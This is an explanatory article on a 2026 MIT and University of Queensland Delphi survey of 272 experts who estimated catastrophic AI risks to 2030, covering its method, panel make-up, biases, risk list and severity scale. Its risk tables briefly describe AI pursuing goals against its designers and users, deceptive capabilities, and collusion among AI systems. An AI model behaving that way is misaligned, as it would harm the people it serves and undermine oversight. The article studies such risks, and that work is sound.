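# The 2026 MIT survey of 272 experts on catastrophic AI risks

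## The survey in outline: who ran it, how, and what it reported

In June 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland in Australia published a survey in which 272 experts judged how much harm artificial intelligence might do by 2030. The researchers divided that harm into 24 risk categories, ranging from biased decisions and fraud to AI-enabled weapons. For 18 of the 24, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was 10% or more, assuming governments and organizations add no further safeguards aimed at AI. A catastrophic outcome means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

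The 10% is an average of opinions. It could not be calculated from past AI catastrophes because there is no record of them. In a footnote to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the paper that reports the survey, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They use 10% as a convenient reference level for comparing the categories, and note that small changes to the wording of the harm scale could move a category across it. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, made the point more loosely to Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, saying "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen".

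In MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against adding up the 18 figures or combining them into one overall chance of catastrophe. The categories overlap, so one disaster could count under several of them. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, another of the researchers, summarized the result as at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over five years. That is fair as a lower bound, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be smaller than the chance of any particular one. But the researchers did not ask the panel for an overall figure.

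### The team and the funder

The experts answered online in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, so events in 2026 could not have influenced their answers. The five years they considered run to September 2030. MIT announced the results on 3 June 2026, and Queensland announced them two days later.

Five people designed and ran the study. Neil Thompson, who supervised it and raised the money, directs MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics and technology of progress in computing. Slattery is a research scientist there. Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and Noetel work both with FutureTech and at the University of Queensland, where Noetel is an associate professor in the School of Psychology. Noetel and Graham did the formal analysis, and Noetel wrote the first draft. The paper lists 188 authors, and many of the other 183 are experts who answered the survey. The paper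 acknowledges that some of them may work for organizations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. The core team declares no competing interests.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, one of the country's biggest banks, funded the survey. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank reviewed the study's design and had no influence on the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. Two of the paper's 188 authors list the bank as their affiliation. In July 2025, two months before the first round, Commonwealth Bank (2025) announced a research collaboration with MIT. One of its first two projects, "Managing AI Risks", was to study how organizations respond to AI risks. The bank said that its behavioural science team would lead the projects in collaboration with Thompson and a second MIT researcher, Renee Gosline. Saeri and colleagues do not say whether the survey is part of "Managing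 AI Risks".

This probably shouldn't worry a reader very much. Two people can't move an average over dozens of raters far, and the team has put its data online, so anyone can check the calculations. The bank's review of the design matters more, because the design determines what the panel is asked, and reanalysis can't recover answers to questions that were never asked. There is no sign that the bank used its review to steer the survey.

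### Why rank risks at all

The survey's 24 risk categories come from an earlier collection by Slattery and colleagues of 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. A list that long is not much help to someone with a fixed budget and a small staff. Saeri and colleagues cite the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which says that organizations have to triage because resources are finite and risks differ in severity. They also cite ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risks of any kind, which recommends weighting the impact of each risk by its likelihood and then spending effort in proportion to the expected harm.

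A 10% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion. It therefore deserves as much effort as a certain loss of $10 billion, if effort is set by expected loss. This rule needs a likelihood and a size for every risk, on a common scale, and for AI those numbers mostly don't exist. The evidence that does exist is hard to compare. Deepfake fraud and privacy violations already hurt people every day, while forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in long-range prediction, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The survey addressed this by having experts judge all 24 categories on one scale of harm and over one time horizon.

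Earlier surveys, including the tournament and Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of thousands of AI researchers about the future of the field, mostly asked about AI as a whole. A single figure for AI may matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to worry, but it gives a hospital or a bank regulator little idea of what to guard against. The new survey compares the risks with one another. For each risk, it also asks which of seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy are exposed, and which of those actors should deal with it.

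The question about who should act comes from research on risk governance, the study of how societies decide which dangers to control and who controls them. Scholars in that field argue that an analysis of risk leads to action only once somebody has worked out who can reduce the risk, who has a duty to, and whose conduct contributes to it. Even a risk that everyone understands can persist if responsibility for it is divided among many people or falls on people who lack the means to act. In the last item, every panelist picked up to three of the 24 categories as personal top concerns, whether or not they had expertise in them.

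The researchers did not ask which safeguards work, what they cost, or how far a given effort would reduce a given risk, all of which a budget-holder would want to know. They concede that their ranking therefore rests on perceived danger and is not a cost-benefit analysis. This limits its use for the purpose they set themselves, because a moderate risk with a cheap fix may well deserve attention before a terrible one that nobody knows how to reduce.

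### The Delphi method

The Delphi method gathers expert judgment on questions that data can't settle, using rounds of questionnaires instead of the usual group discussion. It began at RAND, a research institute founded in 1948 to advise the US Air Force. In the early 1950s the mathematician Olaf Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey used questionnaires to ask seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. After several more rounds, that hundredfold range had narrowed to about twofold, between 167 and 360. The study stayed secret for about ten years. *An Experimental Application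 of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) then gave an open account of such an experiment, and described the aim as getting the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group.

The Delphi method is designed to avoid three problems that Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, identifies in group meetings. The person who talks most tends to sway the group, though talking a lot has little to do with knowing a lot. Much of the discussion serves the participants' own interests and does not help solve the problem. People also tend to shift towards what the others think. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, so nobody can dominate. Between rounds, they see a controlled summary of the group's answers instead of holding an open discussion. At the end, the organizers use a statistic, such as the median or mean of the individual answers, to represent the group's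 opinion. Every answer counts and nobody has to agree to a common position, so considerable disagreement can remain.

The seven bomb experts could have agreed on a wrong number, and Dalkey ran separate experiments to test whether Delphi makes estimates more accurate. He distinguished knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it, from speculation, which has almost none, and called the broad area between them "opinion". He meant Delphi for opinion, and thought it hard to say how useful it is to give a decision-maker "refined speculation". The 24 AI risks seem to include both opinion and speculation. Experts can base cybercrime estimates on damage figures, but there is no historical rate for AI systems that pursue their own goals, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed more about risks of that sort.

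The 2025 survey followed the RAND pattern closely. In September the panelists gave ratings and, if they wished, written reasons. In October they saw the whole group's ratings and anonymized reasons, and could change their own ratings. In November they could do so again after seeing the October results. The questionnaire filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved effort and meant that anyone who changed nothing kept the old answer. Unlike the RAND studies, the survey included language-model summaries of panelists' comments in the feedback, along with the original comments. For the category on AI pursuing its own goals, for instance, the November summary covered both panelists who expected substantial to severe harm and others who thought AI had no real goals to pursue, and panelists could check it against all 12 comments.

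The researchers averaged the experts' probabilities of harm and did not require consensus on them, although the Delphi method is known for producing it. The experts still disagreed sharply at the end about the probability of catastrophe, which is easy to forget when only the average is quoted.

### The two scenarios

The panel estimated the harm from each category under two scenarios. In the first, business as usual, organizations and governments keep to their "existing practices" and add no further measures aimed specifically at the risks of AI. In the second, pragmatic mitigations, they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The headline figure of 18 out of 24 comes from the business-as-usual scenario.

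The business-as-usual scenario assumes that companies and regulators continue whatever they were already doing in late 2025, but add no further measures. Noetel's paraphrase in the University of Queensland release, "if no action is taken", is a little too strong because existing safeguards would continue. MIT's web page for the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, uses the phrase "current trajectories", which errs in the other direction. If governments were already passing new AI rules every year, the current trajectory would include more of them, whereas the scenario excludes them. The definition also doesn't specify whether a law that a parliament has passed, but that has not yet taken effect, counts as an existing practice, so each expert had to decide.

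The second scenario is deliberately vaguer. Saeri and colleagues considered defining it more precisely, for example as a share of GDP spent on mitigation, but decided against it because the experts might have anchored on a number whose practical meaning even they could not judge. Six people who tried out the survey while thinking aloud took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic measures for the near future, as the team had intended. The researchers acknowledge that one expert may still have pictured a few voluntary standards and another a licensing regime. Such differences add noise to any comparison between the scenarios.

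The paper gives no estimate of how likely either scenario is, so its probabilities are conditional on how the world responds. Someone who thinks governments will do more than they were doing in 2025 can accept all the experts' business-as-usual figures and still expect less harm than they suggest.

### Main results

Under business as usual, the five categories with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities (harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident), competitive dynamics (developers or states racing one another), weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. Under pragmatic mitigations, expected severity fell in all 24 categories, but the catastrophic probability was still at least 5% in every category and above 10% in five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and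 unemployment, and power centralization. The panel judged AI users and affected stakeholders (people subject to AI decisions) to be the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. It gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies).

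## Who the 272 experts were and how they were chosen

Saeri and colleagues defined an expert as someone whose knowledge, work or research bears on "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms" from AI. Such people don't always know how to build AI. People who study a danger professionally may well see it differently from other people, so this definition could affect every probability in the survey.

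### Recruitment

The team recruited participants in four ways. It emailed people in a database it had built from conference attendees, publication authors and professional referrals. It also asked participants to nominate colleagues (snowball sampling), posted a public form for people to nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks.

The researchers could track responses only for the emails and the nominations. They invited 826 people through those two channels, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 belong to the panel of 272, the other 109 came through the public form or professional networks. There is no response rate for that part of the panel because nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it.

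The 20% response rate is respectable, and higher than in two other surveys of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, heard back from 15% of the researchers they contacted in 2023. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, wrote to almost 100,000 authors of AI papers in 2024 and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed were about 4% of the number of invitations.

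Members of the MIT panel needed either two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Relevant roles included jobs at AI research labs, safety organizations, government AI agencies and think tanks, and university posts focused on AI risk. Peer-reviewed papers, policy documents and widely read preprints all counted as contributions. The team applied these criteria through screening questions at the start of the survey, so it relied largely on what people said about themselves.

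Of the 272 experts, 269 had the two years of experience, 231 had the three research contributions and 228 had both, so only three qualified on research alone. Two years is short enough that someone who took up AI risk after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 could have qualified by September 2025. Saeri and colleagues don't report how many panelists had two years' experience and how many had ten.

In all, 214 people (79%) finished all three rounds. Losing one person in five is a modest loss for a three-round survey.

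### The make-up of the panel

The panelists came from 37 countries, but most of them lived in North America or Europe. Saeri and colleagues give a region for only 211 of the 272. Of those, 91 (43%) were in North America, 76 (36%) in Europe, 17 in Asia, 15 in Oceania, 6 in the Middle East, 3 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 2 in Africa. Oceania's count was probably close to Asia's because of the Queensland researchers' own contacts.

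Such a skew is common in expert surveys. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), a survey of 54 specialists, 91% were in Europe or North America. The skew's effect on the results is less clear. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, reports in its *FAQ* that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than others to respond. Those who did respond gave higher median probabilities of human extinction or disempowerment. If AI-risk specialists differ in the same way, the shortage of Asian panelists lowered the MIT averages.

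Of the 269 panelists whose gender appears in the data, 68% were men, 26% were women and 5% were labelled "other". Saeri and colleagues call this imbalance common in AI, where some surveys have had 90% male respondents. They cite *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed authors at two leading machine-learning conferences. Men made up 91% of those who answered and 89% of those who didn't, so the MIT panel was much more balanced than that field. AI Impacts reports that women in the 2023 survey tended to expect less extreme outcomes than men, whether good or bad. More women on the MIT panel might therefore have lowered the catastrophic probabilities a little.

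The data on employers cover 227 people. Universities employed 102 of them (45%) and other research organizations 54 (24%). Another 30 worked for ordinary companies, 20 for other organizations, 12 for governments, and nine (4%) for frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Governments and frontier companies, which the panel held largely responsible for dealing with AI risks, together employed only 21 of the 227.

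MIT says the panel included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, risk managers from banks and other large companies, and professors at Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua. Many of the panelists are also among the paper's 188 authors, who include a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and people from IBM Research, the telecoms company MTN and a centre for human factors research. Nearly 40 describe themselves as independent.

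### Panelists as authors

Unusually for a survey, some respondents became co-authors of the paper about their answers. Saeri and colleagues also thank 54 other panelists by name, along with others who chose to stay anonymous. Even if all 183 authors outside the core team were on the panel, at least 35 of the 272 panelists are not named in the paper. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* counts the two authors from Commonwealth Bank as panelists.

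According to the competing-interests statement, the team collected all answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, "limiting the potential for individual interests to influence results", and nobody with a competing interest took part in the design or analysis. These measures deal well enough with a single panelist who wants to promote an employer's cause. They do less about a bias that many panelists share, because neither anonymity nor averaging removes it. People who work on AI risk gain funding and attention when the public takes AI risk seriously, though that doesn't make them dishonest, and most of them presumably took up the work because they were already worried.

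The other authors also reviewed and edited the manuscript, so the paper's call for "urgent, concrete action" is partly the panel's interpretation of its own answers.

### How many people rated each category

Each panelist marked the categories in which they had expertise and estimated severity only for those, so no probability in the survey comes from all 272 experts. Lack of transparency, meaning the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions, had the most raters (163), and environmental harm had the fewest (34). The number of people who answered an invitation was also 163, by coincidence.

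The table gives the number of raters for ten categories, including every one that the panel ranked among the five most severe. The last column shows how far the average would move if one rater changed their probability of a catastrophic outcome from 0% to 100%.

| Risk category | Raters | Share of panel | Effect of one rater (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 60% | 0.6 |
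| Governance failure | 155 | 57% | 0.6 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | 46% | 0.8 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 44% | 0.8 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 31% | 1.2 |
| Power centralization | 80 | 29% | 1.3 |
| False information | 71 | 26% | 1.4 |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 25% | 1.5 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 24% | 1.5 |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 13% | 2.9 |

Environmental harm stayed above 10% even under pragmatic mitigations, but that result is based on answers from one panelist in eight. Margins of error are wider for categories with fewer respondents.

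The panelists were generous in judging their own expertise. Across the 24 categories, which range from toxic content to bioweapons and the labour market, they claimed expertise 2,296 times, or in more than eight categories each on average. Few people can have deep knowledge of eight such subjects, so "relevant knowledge", the phrase Saeri and colleagues use for what a rater needed, is probably a better description than "expertise".

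### Worried people may have volunteered

People who think AI is dangerous have more reason to complete three rounds of questions about its dangers than people who think the subject is overblown. If the more worried experts volunteered more readily, all the averages are too high. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts who nominate themselves for surveys of AI risk "may be systematically more concerned" than their peers, but they don't estimate the size of the effect. The obvious test would be to compare the panelists who came through the public form with those who answered an invitation, but they don't report that comparison.

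If the 80% of invited experts who didn't complete the survey would have given catastrophic probabilities half as high as those who did, the average for everyone invited would be 60% of the reported average. Dangerous capabilities would fall from 21.5% to about 13%, still above the 10% line, but any category with a reported average below about 17% would drop under it. The figure of half is invented, but the example suggests that the count of 18 categories is much more fragile than the finding that specialists see a serious chance of catastrophe in the worst few.

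The fullest evidence on whether worried people were more likely to volunteer comes from the 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have taken part because AI frightened them. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

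AI Impacts was defending its own work here, which had drawn criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected the group's funders of influencing how it framed the questions. The funders included backers of effective altruism, a movement in which many people treat AI catastrophe as a priority. But biased framing would affect all respondents, and it wouldn't explain why the unconcerned gave the same median as everyone else. Comparing their answers is still a good way to check whether volunteering skewed the results.

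The AI Impacts test provides little reassurance about the MIT survey. The MIT team had to screen people for work on AI risk, so it could hardly hide the survey's subject, and a public form made it easy for highly motivated people to put themselves forward. AI Impacts also tested a median, whereas the MIT figures are means. A small group of very worried people can raise a mean substantially while barely changing the median. On one of the extinction questions that Grace and colleagues asked in 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%.

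Other attempts to find out what non-respondents think have been inconclusive. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey, one researcher refused with the words "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to answer. Three did, and their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did, but three people are too few to settle the question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents and ruled out a large bias from the demographic traits it measured. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison and also found little cause for concern. However, demographic data can't show whether non-respondents were less afraid of AI.

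### Specialists may overrate their own subject

Panelists rated severity only in their own areas, so a tendency to overrate one's own subject would raise the averages in all 24 categories. A specialist in AI-enabled fraud, for example, might overrate it because they have seen many cases and may have chosen the subject because it seemed important. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have "particularly heightened levels of concern" about the risks they know best. They accepted this because they thought generalists lacked the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart.

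If specialists in every field exaggerate by about the same amount, the ranking is still correct even though the probabilities are too high. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked 53 specialists about research priorities in AI reliability and security, relied on this idea. It had experts answer within their own areas, partly to try to spread any bias evenly. The anonymous answers made it impossible to check whether experts had favoured their own fields.

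All 272 panelists in the MIT survey chose their top three concerns from the full list, which allows a rough check of whether specialists overrate the risks they study. Competitive dynamics ranked second for severity among the 68 people who rated it but was not among the whole panel's five most common top concerns, as one would expect if specialists overrate their subject. Overreliance on AI showed the opposite pattern. Its 111 raters ranked it 20th for severity, while it was the whole panel's eighth most common top concern, so the people who claimed to know the subject seem to have been less worried about it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's expertise may seem larger, or that panelists cared about things the severity scale misses. The two questions differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the overreliance result is evidence against the idea that specialists inflate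 every risk they study.

The experts' generous claims of expertise also slightly reduce the risk of bias towards their own fields, because someone who rates eight categories has less reason to favour any one of them than a specialist who rates only one.

### Risk specialists and AI researchers at large

MIT Sloan describes the panelists as people who "specialize in AI risk assessment", but its press release headline calls them "international AI experts". Readers could easily take the headline to mean people who build AI, and surveys of AI researchers in general have sometimes found much less concern.

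O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers in an open question what one thing most worried them about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3% named existential risk. When asked to weigh risks against benefits, 87% said the benefits were at least as great as the risks, and only 9% said the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers regard AI as a fairly normal technology. They criticize surveys that ask for probabilities of disaster, arguing that such figures hide how uncertain and divided researchers are.

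The apparent contrast with the MIT panel may come partly from the questions, which were very different. Someone can give an AI catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, or believe that AI's benefits will outweigh its harms. Many researchers seem to combine such views. In the 2023 survey, 68% of participants thought good long-run outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Across the whole sample, 38% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Human extinction is far worse than the MIT survey's threshold for catastrophe, but the 2023 question didn't have the MIT survey's five-year limit. Respondents in both surveys of researchers, like the MIT panel, ranked people misusing AI high among their concerns.

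Opinion in the wider field may also have moved since then. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 35% of researchers said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions were worded differently, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

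Even so, specialists in AI risk probably do give higher probabilities than other AI researchers. Grace and colleagues noticed that participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, and nearly everyone on the MIT panel had worked on the subject for at least two years. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether people worry because they know the subject or study it because they were already worried. Only the first explanation would be a reason to trust the MIT panel over AI researchers in general.

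*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) points out that the estimates of AI researchers in general may also be biased downwards, because people who think AI very dangerous are less likely to spend their lives building it. Researchers who work on image recognition also have no special insight into bioweapons or the job market, so the MIT team had good reason to prefer specialists for comparing 24 kinds of harm. Specialists' ability to estimate the probability of catastrophe is more doubtful, since subject experts in long-range forecasting contests have often given extreme outcomes higher odds than trained forecasters did.

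## The 24 risks and what counts as catastrophic

The researchers gave every panelist a list of 24 risk categories and a scale for measuring harm, both adapted from earlier work. Both leave a good deal open to interpretation, so two experts who expected the same future could have given quite different probabilities.

### The AI Risk Repository

The list comes from the AI Risk Repository, a public database of the AI risks that researchers, companies and governments have written about. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, asked their authors what else to include, and checked the works that these documents cited and the works that cited them. They recorded each risk as its source presented it. The first version drew on 43 documents. By March 2025 the team had added 22 more documents, bringing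 the total to 1,612 risks. The survey paper cites a later version with 1,725 risks.

The team began with the existing classification that seemed to suit the risks best. When a risk didn't fit, they changed the categories or added new ones, and they repeated this until the scheme worked. The final version has 24 categories in seven groups. A separate scheme, which the survey didn't use, sorts the same risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the harm is intended, and whether it occurs before or after the system is deployed.

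The best argument for using the repository is its coverage. The average source document covered eight of the 24 categories, and the broadest covered 19. Saeri and colleagues also considered the categories in NIST's risk framework and the risk tiers in the European Union's AI Act, but found them too narrow, too closely tied to particular regulations, or at the wrong level of detail.

The table shows all 24 categories. The last column gives each one's share of the 1,612 risks in the earlier version of the repository.

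| Group | Risk category | What it covers | Share of listed risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination | Unequal treatment of people, often by race or gender | 6% |
| | Toxic content | Exposure to hate speech, violence, abuse or harmful advice | 8% |
| | Unequal performance | AI that works less well for some groups than for others | 1% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy | Leaking or inferring personal information without consent | 5% |
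| | AI security vulnerabilities | Flaws that let attackers break into or manipulate AI systems | 7% |
| Misinformation | False information | Falsehoods that AI produces or spreads inadvertently | 3% |
| | Loss of consensus reality | Personalized misinformation that erodes shared facts | 1% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and influence | Deliberate propaganda, surveillance and censorship on a large scale | 6% |
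| | Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to attack, build weapons or cause mass harm | 5% |
| | Fraud and scams | Cheating, impersonation, blackmail and targeted manipulation | 5% |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance | Misplaced trust in AI, or emotional or practical dependence on it | 4% |
| | Loss of human agency | Handing over key decisions to AI, so that people lose control | 3% |
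| Socioeconomic and environmental | Power centralization | Concentration of power and wealth among those who control AI | 4% |
| | Inequality and unemployment | Lost jobs, worse jobs and wider social gaps | 3% |
| | Devaluation of human effort | Less reward and respect for human skill and creativity | 2% |
| | Competitive dynamics | Developers or states racing one another and cutting corners | 1% |
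| | Governance failure | Rules and oversight that don't keep pace with AI | 4% |
| | Environmental harm | Energy use, materials and carbon emissions | 4% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals | AI acting against the goals or values of its designers, its users or people in general | 7% |
| | Dangerous capabilities | Abilities such as deception or weapons design that could lead to mass harm | 4% |
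| | Lack of robustness | AI that fails or makes errors when conditions change | 9% |
| | Lack of transparency | Difficulty in understanding how AI reaches decisions | 3% |
| | AI welfare | The treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer | Under 1% |
| | Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion or chain failures among interacting AI systems | 3% |

The shares measure how often people had written about a risk, which is a poor guide to how severe the panel thought it was. Competitive dynamics made up only 1% of the listed risks, but the panel ranked it second for severity.

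### Overlapping categories

Saeri and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the list's categories are mutually exclusive. In their notes on the design, they say that the list's creators meant them to be, and that this was important because experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. In a footnote to the results, they say, more accurately, that Slattery and colleagues put each risk in its most relevant category and did not treat the categories as mutually exclusive.

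That footnote is meant to separate dangerous capabilities from weapons and cyberattacks. Harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could result from misuse, misalignment or accident alike. But using AI as a weapon is a form of misuse, so the rule can't fully separate the two, and Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI-assisted bioweapon plausibly fits both. One panelist counted casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine under dangerous capabilities, although under the footnote's rule the deliberate use of weapons would fall under weapons and cyberattacks.

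The averages suggest that panelists didn't apply the definitions very strictly. Dangerous capabilities covers mass harm from malicious people and from misaligned AI, so it should include most of the catastrophes in two other categories, "weapons and cyberattacks" and "AI pursuing its own goals". The panel put the probability of catastrophe at 21% for the first of these and about 17% for the second. If the two dangers were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 34%, but the average for dangerous capabilities was only 21.5%. Perhaps the experts thought the two would usually occur together. It seems more likely that they rated each category by its name and the examples that came to mind, and partly different groups of people rated the three.

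The three categories about untruths also overlap. A government might fake a video as propaganda (disinformation and influence), a chatbot might then repeat the video's claims as fact (false information), and a recommendation system might show it mainly to people who already believe it (loss of consensus reality). One panelist justified a rating for false information by citing the cost of scams, which have their own category.

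Other categories are so broad that two raters may have pictured very different risks. The weapons and cyberattacks category, for example, includes both national programmes to build autonomous weapons and a lone individual misusing an ordinary AI tool. The team accepted this because splitting the categories would have lengthened an already long questionnaire.

### Causes listed beside their effects

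Competitive dynamics and governance failure are dangerous mainly because they make other risks on the list worse. A race between AI companies doesn't kill anyone directly, but it may lead a company to rush out something that does. Several panelists counted this later harm in their ratings. One gave governance failure a 40% catastrophic probability and called it "a direct cause of other harms". Another revised their scores for competitive dynamics after concluding that severe scenarios often begin with developers cutting corners on safety.

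Others did the opposite. One panelist rated lack of transparency low because its effects were "better captured by follow-on risks", and another described multi-agent risks as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in their own right. Either approach is reasonable, but the published definitions and instructions don't settle which to use. Some of the disagreement within these categories may therefore be about where to record a harm rather than whether it will happen.

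Suppose a company racing its rivals releases a model under weak regulation, and terrorists use it to make a pathogen that kills two million people. An expert who gives this scenario a 10% chance could enter 10% under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. This one scenario could then bring four of the 18 categories to the 10% threshold.

There is still a good case for listing causes, because a regulator may find it easier to slow an AI race than to stop every terrorist, and a list of only final harms would leave out that option. But the list can mislead readers who compare a cause with one of its effects as if the two were separate dangers.

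### The severity scale

The category names don't specify how severe the harm is. Loss of privacy, for example, could mean one leaked address or a state that watches everybody. To measure harm, the team adapted a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and a set of severity levels by Simon Mylius, a co-author of the survey paper. CSET distinguishes tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which has no material or physical effect or can't be observed directly.

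The finished scale has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. It describes each level in ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The table shows three of the ten.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
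| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
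| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Saeri and colleagues wanted a single scale for all kinds of harm, concrete enough for experts to use consistently and short enough not to tire them. They call theirs the best they could find. Such a scale implies that harms on the same level are about equally bad, which is hard to believe here. Election interference is on the same level as a $10,000 loss, and an authoritarian takeover is on the same level as a $100 million loss.

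The thresholds also imply a dollar value for a human life, and that value changes with the level. The severe level starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which works out to $1 million per death. The catastrophic level, which produced the headlines, starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The same financial loss is therefore equated with ten times as many deaths at the catastrophic level as at the severe level.

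The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* rates reported incidents on a severity scale with the same ten areas, and states, "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". The lack of equivalence matters little when each area has its own rating, but the survey combined all ten areas into one answer, so it needed at least a rough equivalence. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They think agreeing on a better scale would take a separate Delphi study.

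The catastrophic level also has no upper limit. Human extinction and a $100 billion loss both count as level 5, so readers can't tell from an expert's numbers which one the expert had in mind.

### Any one area is enough

According to MIT FutureTech's results page, experts were asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" and divided 100 points among the five levels. If several types of harm were possible, they were instructed to use the highest level that applied. A risk is therefore catastrophic if it reaches the highest level in any one of the ten areas.

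An expert can give a risk a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe while thinking each kind of catastrophe unlikely. If a risk had a 1% chance of crossing the catastrophic threshold in each of the ten areas, and the areas were independent, it would have a 9.6% chance of crossing at least one. The true figure would be lower because harms tend to occur together. A war that kills millions, for example, also destroys property and infrastructure.

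For most of the 24 categories, the financial threshold is probably the easiest to meet, although many people who read about the survey will remember the threshold of a million deaths. The financial threshold is also the easiest to quantify, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on it for that reason.

### Why $100 billion

The team first set the threshold for catastrophic damage at $10 billion. The six people who tested the survey, from AI research, policy and industry, objected that this was too low compared with the other harms at that level. Saeri and colleagues give two further reasons for raising it to $100 billion: some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, and research on global catastrophes usually uses a threshold of $100 billion or more.

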